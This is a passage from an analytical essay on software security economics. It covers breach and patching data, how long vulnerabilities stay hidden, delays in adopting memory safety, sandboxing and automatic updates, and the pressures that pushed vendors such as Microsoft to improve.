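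The sample changed a lot between editions. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the previous edition covered 12,195 breaches. For the 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and collected more records in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. When criminals use one flaw against hundreds of companies, bulk collection adds hundreds of breaches that began with an exploit, so the rise from 20% to 31% may partly reflect how Verizon collected its data.

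It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cyentia, using different records, found that attackers had exploited internet-facing programs in 34% of incidents in 2024, up from 5% in 2016. These shares cover only incidents where the method is known, and one incident can involve several methods. Misuse of real accounts was still the most common method in that data, at 46%. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, describes attackers as increasingly using stolen credentials in *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). The growth in exploits therefore looks real, but the decline in password theft is doubtful.

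Healey and Jain's reading also requires exploits to be the harder option, and many aren't. CISA publishes a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Verizon had evidence of activity against 991 of them in the past year, and attackers targeted nearly half of those 991 almost every day. Only a fifth of the flaws targeted that often had entered the public register of flaws in 2024 or 2025. An attacker using a method that has worked since 2021 doesn't need more skill than one who buys a stolen password.

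These old flaws also count against one of Healey and Jain's expectations, that faster patching would force attackers to keep finding new ones. Some automated attacks may continue long after most targets have installed the patch because they cost very little to run, but Verizon's reading fits the recent evidence better. Healey and Jain may still be right about part of the shift between 2021 and 2024, when companies were patching faster each year.

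### Fixing more flaws and falling behind

Companies had been getting better at patching until 2025. That year, the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data completely fixed 26% of the flaws from CISA's list that they found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They partly fixed 58% and did nothing about 16%. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Verizon counts a flaw as completely fixed only when every copy is repaired. If a company finds a flaw on 200 machines and patches 199, the flaw is only partly fixed. The company is much safer than before, but an attacker may need only the last machine.

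Verizon's main explanation is that there was too much to do. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. The clearest evidence comes from more than a billion records supplied by Qualys, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Each record is one copy of a listed flaw on one system:

| Year | Copies found | Still open after 28 days | Number still open | Number fixed within 28 days |
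|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 45% | 31 million | 38 million |
| 2024 | 296 million | 27% | 80 million | 216 million |
| 2025 | 527 million | 35% | 184 million | 343 million |

Some entries, including the 45%, the 80 million and the whole last column, are derived from Verizon's other figures. The number of organisations hardly changed. They fixed about nine times as many copies within four weeks in 2025 as in 2022, but six times as many were left unfixed. The share left open in 2025 was larger than in the previous year but still smaller than in 2022. Healey and Jain's optimism about patching dates from what turned out to be the best year.

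Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a post for Qualys, describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Qualys benefits when companies worry about their backlog, but even its own data include a less alarming result. Mitchell (2026), in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply*, reports that the median time from detecting a copy of a flaw to closing it stayed steady over the four years. The extra days in Verizon's figure may mostly be the time companies need to reach their last few machines.

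First-week patching barely improved in any year. After seven days, 60% to 70% of the copies were still unpatched, regardless of workload or the organisation's experience. Verizon suggests that this may be close to a limit on how fast companies can patch with their current resources. If attackers begin to exploit a new flaw about five days after its disclosure, as Google found for 2023, most copies are likely to be unpatched when they start. The comparison is rough, because the five days are counted from disclosure and the seven days from when a company detects the flaw.

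A vendor may fix a flaw quickly and still have customers who remain exposed for months, because a company's server may need testing, a planned shutdown and a technician's time before it can take a patch. Browsers have less of this problem because they install most updates silently.

AI probably did little to cause the patching backlog of 2025. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon wrote that AI was speeding up attacks "from months to hours", but Help Net Security points out that the breach data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug finding. Verizon's report also includes an analysis with Anthropic of 793 people or groups who had misused Anthropic's AI models for hacking. They mostly asked for help with well-known techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare ones. AI could easily make the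 next backlog worse, though, because it helps people find flaws faster.

### Weaker targets, uneven gains or flattering figures?

There is good evidence that attackers have turned to products with weaker protection. Tenable (2025), a security company that contributed data to Verizon's 2025 report, reports that edge devices and the virtual private networks (VPNs) staff use to connect from home accounted for 22% of the breaches involving known vulnerabilities in that report. The figure was 3% a year earlier. An attacker who wants a company's files has little reason to spend millions breaking into an employee's phone if a cheap exploit for an old firewall gives access to the same network.

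Attackers can also reach a well-protected company through its suppliers. Verizon found that another firm's product, service or access played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. That figure overlaps with the rise in exploits, because Verizon includes cases where the attacker used a flaw in a vendor's product. Other cases need no flaw in the victim's software. A safer browser or a memory-safe operating system would not have stopped one recent campaign, in which attackers stole the digital keys that connected a sales application called Salesloft Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts, then used the keys to copy the customers' data.

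A second explanation is that the gains stayed with a few vendors, leaving many weaker products for attackers to move to. Healey and Jain distinguish a "security one-percent" of organisations that can afford strong defences from the many near or below a "cyber poverty line". The same divide seems to exist among software makers, though it isn't absolute. The scanning company Veracode found fewer flaws across programs from many firms, a wider improvement than a handful of rich vendors could produce. But those firms had chosen to have their software scanned, and in 2025 almost half of the programs still had at least one flaw of the ten main types.

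The gains may also be smaller than they look. Most of Healey and Jain's indicators come from companies that sell security and see only their own customers. If careful firms are more likely to buy these services, the figures will be better than those for everyone else. If the mix of customers changes, the trend can change even when no firm has improved. Healey and Jain admit that much of their data has problems and describe their aim as good policy rather than science. The 2025 setback in patching also shows how quickly one of their favourable trends can turn.

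This criticism mainly weakens the claim that software in general has become safer. It has much less effect on the claims about phones and browsers, which don't depend on who buys security services. The weaker products around phones and browsers, the slow repair of old flaws and the growing number of machines are together enough to explain why breaches continue. The evidence doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how much each contributed, or of how many more breaches there would have been if phones and browsers hadn't improved.

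## How long did flaws and their remedies wait?

Companies can't start patching a flaw until somebody has found it and told the maker, and that discovery lag often lasts years.

### Secrets that lasted seven years

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied flaws known to one group but not to the public. They worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, and got access to a group of exploit developers' records on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They call the group BUSBY. For 127 of the exploits, they knew when BUSBY had found the flaw and whether anyone else had since made it public.

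These flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found them, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. About a quarter became public within a year and a half, and about a quarter were still secret after nine and a half years. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so a few weeks of work could produce an exploit that remained usable for years.

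Half of the 127 flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to estimate how much longer they would stay that way. They assumed a constant *hazard*, meaning that a secret flaw has the same chance of becoming public each year, however long it has already stayed secret. This produces the same exponential decay as in Google's model of Android's flaws. The average life of a flaw is then 1 divided by the hazard, which they estimated at 0.145 per year, giving 1/0.145 = 6.9 years. Under this model, e^(−0.145 × 9.5), or 25%, of flaws would still be secret after 9.5 years, which matches the records.

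| Years after BUSBY found the flaw | Still secret, by the formula | Still secret, estimated from the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% |
| 5 | 48% | 50% |
| 8 | 31% | 33% |
| 10 | 23% | 20% |

The formula fits worst in the first two years. It predicts that about 17 flaws would become public in the first year, but 26 did. A likely reason is that BUSBY's stock mixed easy flaws, which other people soon found too, with much harder ones. Between the end of the first year and the end of the eighth, the hazard was only about 0.125 a year, so a flaw that survived its first year would take about eight more years, on average, to become public.

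The close match at 9.5 years is partly luck. Only three flaws were still secret and under observation after nine years, and when one of them became public during the tenth, the estimate fell from 33% to 20%.

Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of BUSBY's stock in a typical year. A steady loss at that rate would imply an average life of about 17 years rather than 6.9, but the 5.8% is a share of the whole stock, including flaws in products that nobody maintains any more, flaws that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting code, and flaws whose status nobody could establish. The 5.8% is also the median of yearly figures that varied a great deal. An intelligence agency can use it to help judge how safely it can keep a flaw secret, but estimating the discovery lag from it gives too long a lag.

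The 6.9-year estimate is also biased. BUSBY held back perhaps 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Ablon and Bogart left out seven flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, because those flaws had no discovery dates. All seven had become public, and the exploits built on them had lasted less than a year and a half on average, so including them would have shortened the estimate a little. A much larger omission makes the estimate too short, because it counts only from when BUSBY found the flaw, which might already have been in the code for years.

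Flaws did not come out detectably sooner in open-source programs, even though anybody can read their code. They lasted an estimated 6.5 years in open code and 6.9 in closed code, a difference that means little in a sample this small. No type of flaw lasted detectably longer than the others.

### Counting from the original mistake

To measure the full time between a flaw's introduction and its discovery, researchers have to work backwards from flaws already found and fixed. Ozment and Schechter did this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security their priority. (Anderson and Moore, summarising the study in their review of security economics, gave the system as FreeBSD.) Starting from the version of May 1998, they traced each of 140 flaws that became known over the next seven and a half years to the release that introduced it.

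The 1998 version already contained 87 of the 140 flaws. People took 2.6 years to report the first half of those 87. The true median wait must be longer, because some of the 1998 flaws were still hidden when the study ended, and because the wait is measured from the 1998 release even for mistakes that programmers had made earlier.

Reports of the 1998 flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A constant hazard didn't fit this record. Only one of seven models passed the accuracy tests. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the 1998 flaws by the end of 2005, which would leave about 40 undiscovered in a system that its developers had audited with unusual care.

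Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had earlier found that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery in any given program. Ozment and Schechter report that he saw no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined, and that he estimated the half-life of a flaw at between 10 months and 3.5 years. They had better dates than he did because they went through the code's history by hand, but neither they nor Rescorla could measure how hard people were looking for flaws.

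The later evidence mostly supports Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both products became more secure with age. But they warn that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so the gains may come mainly from repairing existing code.

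The largest study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), covers more than 5,000 flaws in 11 open-source projects. It used the records that programmers keep of every change to a program to estimate when each flaw was introduced. The estimate is a weighted average of the dates when the code involved in the fix had last been edited before the fix. An individual estimate can easily be wrong by two or three years, but the errors largely cancel out in averages. For 1,171 flaws with a known history, the average error was about four months.

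On this measure, flaws lasted an average of about 4.1 years from the mistake to the fix, with a median of three years. That is the longer of the two lifetimes in the earlier estimates for Android. Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years* describes a similar result from GitHub, where many of these projects keep their code.

The average lifetime of a flaw ranged from 2.1 years in Chromium to 7.1 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, with Firefox at 3.7 and the Linux kernel at 4.7. Chromium's figure makes it look better than it should, because the project is young and a flaw can't be older than the program that contains it. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetime of flaws closely followed the age of the code around them.

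A constant hazard fits these data very well for lifetimes up to about 14 years, which covers 98% of the flaws. The same assumption failed for OpenBSD, perhaps because Ozment and Schechter followed one fixed body of old code, whereas programmers kept adding new code to these projects.

The average age of flaws when they are fixed has also risen by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that programmers are still adding flaws at least as fast as they remove them. If the rise came from programmers making fewer new mistakes, short-lived flaws should have become rare and the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape, but it didn't. Their data end in 2020, before Rust could have made much difference. They also found no significant drop in the lifetime of memory errors after projects began using modern *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program huge numbers of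 odd inputs until one makes it fail.

### Flaws older than some of the people looking for them

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Mythos Preview had found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It must have entered the code in 1998 or 1999, so it was there for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes it as a crash bug, which is less serious than a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the machine.

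The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which much other software uses to process video. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's claim that every fuzzer and person who had reviewed the code in that time had missed it.

Anthropic was describing its own product and chose its own examples. But it also reported that the OpenBSD flaw now has a patch, and the system's maintainers are very unlikely to have changed their code for a flaw that wasn't real. Google has given similar evidence about its own software. In 2026, AI tools found a sandbox escape in Chrome that was more than 13 years old.

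A few very old flaws are consistent with the measured averages. With an average life of 4.1 years, and if a flaw's chance of being fixed doesn't change with age, about one flaw in 700 would last 27 years. With Chromium's average of 2.1 years, about one in 500 would last 13. Google fixed more than a thousand security bugs in two versions of Chrome in 2026, so some would probably be that old.

The word "many" is harder to reconcile with the averages. Under the formula, only about 9% of flaws last ten years and fewer than 1% last twenty. Anthropic doesn't give the share, at least in that description, but if it was well above 9%, the earlier studies were too optimistic.

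The hazard depends on the flaw, who is searching for it, and what tools they use. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD that produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Ablon and Bogart had estimated that the time an exploit developer needed to find one flaw and write one exploit cost an employer about $30,000. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because most findings are not working exploits. Still, a search this cheap can shorten the lag for flaws of every age at once, whether a maintainer or an attacker runs it.

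OpenBSD's developers weren't rushing a product to market, and they had audited their code for years. They seem to have missed the flaw for 27 years because of the limits of human attention and the available tools, and there is little sign that they neglected security for commercial reasons.

### Cures that people already knew

The remedy lag is a better place to look for commercial causes, because somebody already knows the remedy. In 1972, a planning study for the US Air Force described a buffer overflow as a method of attack. A supervisor program copied data for users without checking the addresses properly, so a user could write over part of the supervisor and take control of the machine.

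By then programmers had been using bounds checks for about ten years. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, recalled in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that his team's compiler for the language ALGOL 60 had checked every array access while the program ran. Years later the team asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off for speed, and they all said no. Hoare complained that language designers still hadn't learned the lesson, and said that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such precautions would have been illegal long ago.

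Those customers knew how often such errors spoiled their own results, so they could see what the checks were worth, and selling a slower but safer compiler made commercial sense. Buyers usually get no such warning of a security flaw, because the program works normally until somebody attacks it.

The first famous attack came in November 1988, when the Morris worm spread to several thousand computers on the early internet. It spread partly by overflowing a buffer in a program that read text with `gets`, a standard C function that can't check how much room the buffer has. C already had a safer function that takes the buffer's length, but the C standards committee didn't remove `gets` until 2011, 23 years after the worm. The delay was due to compatibility rather than speed, since old programs still called `gets` and would have broken without it.

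For the three main defences, the dates are roughly as follows.

| Remedy | First known cure | First major incident | First mass product | Coverage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety in system software | Early 1960s for bounds checks; 2015 for the first stable version of Rust | 1988: Morris worm | 2021: Android 12 | Growing in new Android code, but over 70% of the platform was still C, C++ or assembly in 2025; small shares of Windows, Linux and Chrome |
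| Sandboxing | 1975: two MIT computer scientists set out the principle of least privilege | 2004: hacked websites infect visitors through Internet Explorer | 2008: Chrome | Major browsers and phone apps; many desktop programs still run with all the user's permissions |
| Automatic updates | 1998: Windows Update, which the user had to start | 2001: Code Red worm, a month after Microsoft's patch | 2008: Chrome's silent updates | Browsers and supported phones; much weaker for company servers and household devices |

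Several of these dates are matters of judgement. Browsers ran small Java programs in a sandbox from the mid-1990s but did not sandbox themselves. Internet Explorer on Windows Vista had a sandbox more than a year before Chrome did, though a weaker one. A version of Windows from 2000 could download updates automatically but asked the owner before installing them. Using these earlier dates would shorten the lags for sandboxing and updates by one to perhaps a dozen years.

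### Six years or fifty?

Memory safety has the longest lag, and its length depends mostly on when the clock starts. If it stops when Android 12 became the first version of Android to include Rust, the choices look like this:

| Starting point | Year | Years until Android 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force study describes the attack | 1972 | 49 |
| Hoare's lecture | 1980 | 41 |
| The Morris worm | 1988 | 33 |
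| Java brings garbage collection to ordinary programmers | 1996 | 25 |
| First stable version of Rust | 2015 | 6 |

By the definition of remedy lag, the wait could have started even earlier. Hoare's compiler was checking array bounds in the early 1960s, which would make the lag nearly 60 years. But bounds checks prevent only overflows, and garbage collection, though almost as old, was unsuitable for an operating system's core or a phone's modem. On a strict view, no remedy for the whole class of memory-safety flaws existed for such software until Rust, which Google took only six years to adopt.

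The end date is just as doubtful. Android 12 contained only a little Rust, and most system software still has almost none. If "wide use" means use in most of the world's operating systems, the wait that began in 1972 has lasted 54 years so far.

The six-year figure measures how quickly a very rich firm acted once it had a practical tool, while the 49-year figure measures how long people were exposed after an expert had described the danger in writing. The second is closer to what users care about, though blaming vendors for all 49 years would be unfair.

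### How much of the delay was technical?

In the 1970s, speed was a good reason to leave out array bounds checks. Computers were slow and had little memory, and checking every array access slowed programs enough for customers to notice. That reason weakened as machines became faster, yet C and C++ compilers still left the checks out unless programmers asked for them. Java's success in business software from the late 1990s showed that many companies would accept slower programs in return for fewer memory bugs. For ordinary applications, most of the delay after that came from habit, existing code and the cost of changing.

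The strongest technical excuse, which held until 2015, is that there was no suitable language for low-level work. More investment might have produced one sooner. Many of the ideas behind Rust, such as having the compiler track which part of a program may use a piece of data, came from academic research in the 1980s and 1990s. A Mozilla employee began the language as a personal project in 2006, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, started paying for its development in 2009. The first stable version came out in 2015. A firm with Microsoft's resources could probably have started a similar project around 2000, although it might well have failed.

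One large customer, the US Defense Department, did insist on safer code. It commissioned the language Ada, first standardized in the early 1980s, which checks array bounds unless the programmer turns the checks off. Ada became common in aircraft and weapons, where the buyer clearly bore the consequences of a software failure, but it never caught on among firms that made software for offices and homes.

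Compatibility is partly a technical problem and partly a commercial one, because rewriting old C is expensive and customers expect their old programs to keep running. For example, Microsoft sold Windows NT from 1993, which could stop one user's programs from accessing another's files. Its home versions of Windows lacked that protection until Windows XP in 2001, partly because they had to run older software on cheap machines. Microsoft already had the technology, but it judged that home customers wanted other things more.

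Memory was an obstacle to browser sandboxes because splitting a browser into many processes uses a lot of it. A typical home computer of the mid-1990s had perhaps eight megabytes and could hardly have run Chrome's design. By the early 2000s home computers had enough memory, so perhaps five or more of the 33 years between the principle and the product are hard to excuse on technical grounds.

Automatic updates had the strongest technical reason for arriving late. A 100-megabyte update takes about four hours over a 56-kilobit modem, and many households in the late 1990s paid for their connection by the minute. Silent updating followed within a few years of homes getting broadband.

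Flaws remain in old code after a company adopts a remedy, as Android shows. If a company stopped writing C++ at the end of 2026, the formula predicts that 9% of the flaws then remaining in its C++ code would still be undiscovered at the end of 2036, assuming an average life of 4.1 years, or 23% with Ablon and Bogart's 6.9 years. Better AI searches could lower both figures, but no large maker of operating systems has yet stopped writing C or C++.

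## What drove the improvement?

Large software makers could have sandboxed browsers or automated updates some years before they did, so invention alone doesn't explain when they acted. Customers may have demanded more secure products, attackers and researchers may have embarrassed the firms that sold insecure ones, or governments may have intervened. Microsoft faced all of these pressures in the early 2000s, so it is a natural first case.

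### Microsoft after the worms

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 350,000 computers in under 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Gartner, a firm that advises corporate buyers of technology, then urged companies hit by both to consider other web servers.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, wrote to every employee on 15 January 2002, telling them to fix security problems rather than add features when they couldn't do both. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the wider programme, which also covered privacy, reliability and business practices, grew out of a proposal by another executive, Craig Mundie. A conference slide, USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 programmers would stop development in February for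 security training. If each programmer cost $150,000 a year, a full month of this would have cost about $88 million, or 0.3% of Microsoft's annual sales.

Microsoft's customers had wanted a security initiative like this for years. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who was surprised that Microsoft was "only now 'hearing'" complaints that its users had long been making loudly. The Register similarly argued that only years of public humiliation had persuaded Microsoft to stop malicious attachments from launching automatically in Outlook, its email program.

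Complaints had little effect while most customers had no alternative. By 2002, the worms had made the damage public. *Gates* (Fisher, 2002) described the memo as an effort to repair Microsoft's reputation just before it launched the .Net Framework, a set of tools for building programs and online services. Few companies would run their business on such services if they expected another Code Red, so Microsoft had a commercial motive to improve security, which the attacks had made urgent.

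Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top. Even so, progress was slow. CRN's *Gates Memo* reported that Gates sent millions of customers, partners and employees an update on the programme in January 2003. Two days later, the Slammer worm spread around the world through Microsoft's database software. The Blaster worm followed in August and attacked home computers too.

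Windows XP already included a firewall that could have blocked Blaster's route into most home computers, but Microsoft had shipped it switched off. In August 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 switched it on, pressed owners to accept automatic updates and added protection against some memory attacks. Microsoft had moved programmers from the next version of Windows to finish the service pack. Microsoft did not change the firewall setting until two and a half years after Gates's memo, by which time two more worms had spread.

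Ten years after the memo, Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported that experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become significantly harder to compromise. The sequence of events suggests the worms mattered a great deal, though it can't prove that Microsoft would have done nothing without them. Its customers were moving their business online anyway, so security would have become more valuable to them.

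### A customer with half a million computers

John Gilligan became the US Air Force's chief information officer in November 2001. According to Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010), he found that the Air Force was spending more on cleaning up after flaws in Microsoft's software than on buying it. With help from Tony Sager of the National Security Agency, he also found that 85% of successful attacks on military and civilian Windows systems resulted from how people had configured and patched them.

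In March 2002, Acohido reported in *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* that Gilligan, the Air Force CIO, had told Microsoft's senior executives he expected better security and warned that the company could lose the Air Force as a customer. A year later, he urged the whole software industry to reduce flaws in its products, according to Government Executive's *Air Force CIO urges software firms to excise vulnerabilities* (2003).

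The Air Force stayed with Microsoft, signing a new contract in November 2004 that Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* (2004) valued at $509 million. The contract replaced 38 separate ones and ran for six years, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*. Lopez's *New agreement will strengthen network security* puts the number of computers at about 525,000, so the contract cost roughly $160 per computer per year, including support.

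In return, the Air Force got a version of Windows XP that Microsoft had already configured securely. In *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*, Schneier relays a report that Microsoft agreed quickly and that its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, got personally involved. Schneier sees the deal as support for his long-standing argument that governments should use their buying power to improve software. In 2007 the White House went further and required federal agencies to use a standard secure configuration.

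Gilligan used an ordinary market tactic, threatening to buy elsewhere. But it worked because he could see the cost of insecurity in his own budget, had an intelligence agency to diagnose the problem, and represented half a million machines. A family with one computer had none of these advantages. The contract brought in only about 0.2% of Microsoft's annual sales, so the example it set for other customers probably mattered more than the money.

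Pressure from the Air Force doesn't explain Microsoft's original change of course, though. Gilligan's public warning came two months after Gates's memo, and there is no record in these accounts of him meeting Microsoft's executives before the memo. His pressure may have helped keep the programme going and improved the settings customers received.

### Does publishing a flaw speed up its repair?

Researchers who publish flaws can put similar pressure on vendors without buying anything. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a public forum. They compared flaws that became public before the vendor had a patch with flaws that stayed private, and estimated how publication changed the chance that a vendor still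 working on a patch would release it on any given day.

One study found that publicly disclosing a flaw made the vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch nearly two and a half times as high. If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is private, half of such flaws will have a patch after 69 days. If disclosure raises the chance to 2.5%, half will have one after about 27 days. The study also found that vendors acted faster on severe flaws, and that open-source projects were faster than commercial vendors.

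A simple plot of data from the same study gives a different impression. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, compared how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went without a patch, and presented the result as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. The two groups may contain different kinds of flaws, however, as these invented numbers show:

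| Type of flaw | Private reports | Average wait | Public reports | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 30 days | 20 | 20 days |
| Minor | 20 | 120 days | 80 | 80 days |
| All | 100 | 48 days | 100 | 68 days |

Here publication cuts the wait for a patch by a third for both severe and minor flaws, yet public flaws take longer to patch overall because most of them are minor. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang took severity into account, so their estimate deserves more weight than the plot. It may still be wrong if disclosure depended on something they couldn't measure. For example, if researchers give vendors that patch quickly more time before publishing, public flaws will tend to be in slow vendors' software, and the estimate will understate the effect of disclosure.

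### What publicity costs the vendor

Vendors may hurry to fix flaws because investors notice them. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Telang and Wattal examined 147 announcements of flaws in 18 firms' products. They compared each firm's actual share price with the price predicted from the overall market's movement. On average, a firm lost about 0.6% of its value when an announcement came out.

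A software firm's shares can easily move 3% in a day for unrelated reasons, so a 0.6% effect couldn't be detected from a single announcement. Averaging over 147 announcements reduces that random movement to about 0.25%, small enough for the effect to stand out. A firm worth $100 billion would lose $600 million in market value, far more than most patches cost. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, when the vendor had no patch ready, and when it was small or faced more competition.

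These results suggest that vendors bear some of the cost of insecurity, though perhaps only briefly, because share prices reflect what investors expect and investors may later decide that they overreacted. Announcements of flaws are also far more common now than in the study's period, 1999 to 2004, and investors learn little from one more flaw in a browser that receives hundreds of fixes a month.

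In *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* (2012), the security writer Bruce Schneier explained how publicity could lead vendors to write more secure software, as well as fix flaws faster. A vendor will build software securely from the start if that costs less than the bad press and patching that would otherwise follow. Suppose secure design costs $5 million and a published flaw costs the vendor $8 million. If the flaw is certain to become public, secure design pays. If the chance is only 50%, the expected cost of the flaw falls to $4 million, and the vendor saves money on average by taking the risk. Schneier worried that exploit brokers were weakening the incentive for secure design in this way, because they pay researchers to keep flaws secret.

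The vendor takes harm to customers into account only because of the bad press it causes. Schneier admitted that this incentive was imperfect but thought it the best available.

### Deadlines and rewards

Vendors could once easily ignore flaws that researchers reported privately. Google's Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not there is a patch. The team's own review found that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

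These figures have no comparison group, and the vendors might have become faster anyway. Most of the flaws were also in the products of large firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Google itself. The high repair rate does show that 90 days was a realistic limit for these vendors, which weakens the claim that they had needed much longer for technical reasons.

Publication also helps attackers, at least for a while. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 15 months, in about nine of which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them. A disclosure deadline therefore makes some customers less safe in the short run so that vendors will respond faster in future.

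Bug bounties, which vendors pay for reports of flaws, give researchers another reason not to sell to brokers. Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* reported that Google was paying up to $200,000 for an Android flaw when the broker Zerodium raised its top offer for an iPhone exploit to $2 million. Marten Mickos, who ran the bounty firm HackerOne, argued that buyers with bad intentions have to offer 20 times as much because most researchers prefer to see flaws fixed. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to vendors, had just published more than 1,400 advisories in a year, its most ever.

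Bounties can't explain how the improvement began. Microsoft started its main bounty programme in 2013 and Apple in 2016, long after Service Pack 2 and the first sandboxed phones. Bounties are better understood as a way for firms already looking for flaws to get more people to help.

### Competition helps, up to a point

If customers punish vendors that leave them exposed, vendors with competitors should patch faster than those without. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tested this using flaws that appeared in more than one vendor's product, perhaps because the products shared a component. It found that the more vendors shared a flaw, the faster each one patched it, whether the others were direct rivals or sold in different markets.

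*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, an earlier workshop paper by Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), estimated that competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. The threat that another vendor would patch first, and so reveal the flaw, brought it forward by about 24 days. A vendor whose product had 10% higher sales patched about 2.5 days sooner. The published estimates may differ, but the workshop figures suggest that rivals put pressure on a vendor partly because their patches can reveal its flaws.

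When several vendors share a flaw, some patch it much later than others. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected the products of several organisations, all authorised to assign official numbers to flaws. The median fix came four days after disclosure, but the typical gap between the first vendor's patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year. Attackers can use the first patch to learn how to attack the slowest vendor's customers.

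In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Jo (2017) studied competition in the browser market using 586 flaws patched between 2007 and 2016. She found that vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, but a very dominant firm patched more slowly. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), reached the same conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018.

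Her model explains why fewer competitors could be better. Users pay nothing for a browser, so vendors compete on security and earn money from each user through advertising. If *n* identical vendors compete, each chooses the security level

*s* = √[(1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/*φ*]

where *B* is the share of users who never switch, *a* is the revenue per user and *φ* is the cost of improving security. If we set *a*/*φ* to 1, the results are:

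| Number of vendors | Security if everyone may switch | Security if half never switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Security is best with two vendors. A monopolist spends nothing on it because its users can't leave, while each of ten vendors has a small share of the revenue and less reason to pay for a costly improvement.

The model assumes that users choose browsers according to how secure they really are, which contradicts the lemons argument. Jo's data still offer some support for the conclusion, though they measure only how quickly vendors released patches. Chrome's market share also rose during much of this period, while the industry was learning to patch faster, and the effects of the two may be hard to separate.

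Platform makers, whose products connect users with outside developers, face a related pressure. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) argues that competition disciplines a platform's security as it does its prices, and that rival platforms can coexist only if neither is insecure enough to drive its users to the other. This gives a platform a reason to be secure enough to keep its users, but not necessarily more secure than that.

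Some browser and phone makers went well beyond that. Google accepted higher memory use to isolate websites, and Apple spent five years on its memory protection. Both firms are large enough to recover much of the benefit. Google earns advertising revenue when people use the web, so it loses money if they become afraid to, whichever browser was to blame. Apple sells both the phone and its operating system and markets them as private, so it can't pass the blame to a supplier. Google's move to Rust also turned out to save engineering time.

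Outsiders still influenced these decisions. Spectre had made site isolation urgent for Google, and Apple was responding to spyware that journalists and university researchers had been exposing since 2016. Competition made both companies willing to pay for security, but attacks or published findings often determined which protections they paid for.

### What governments contributed

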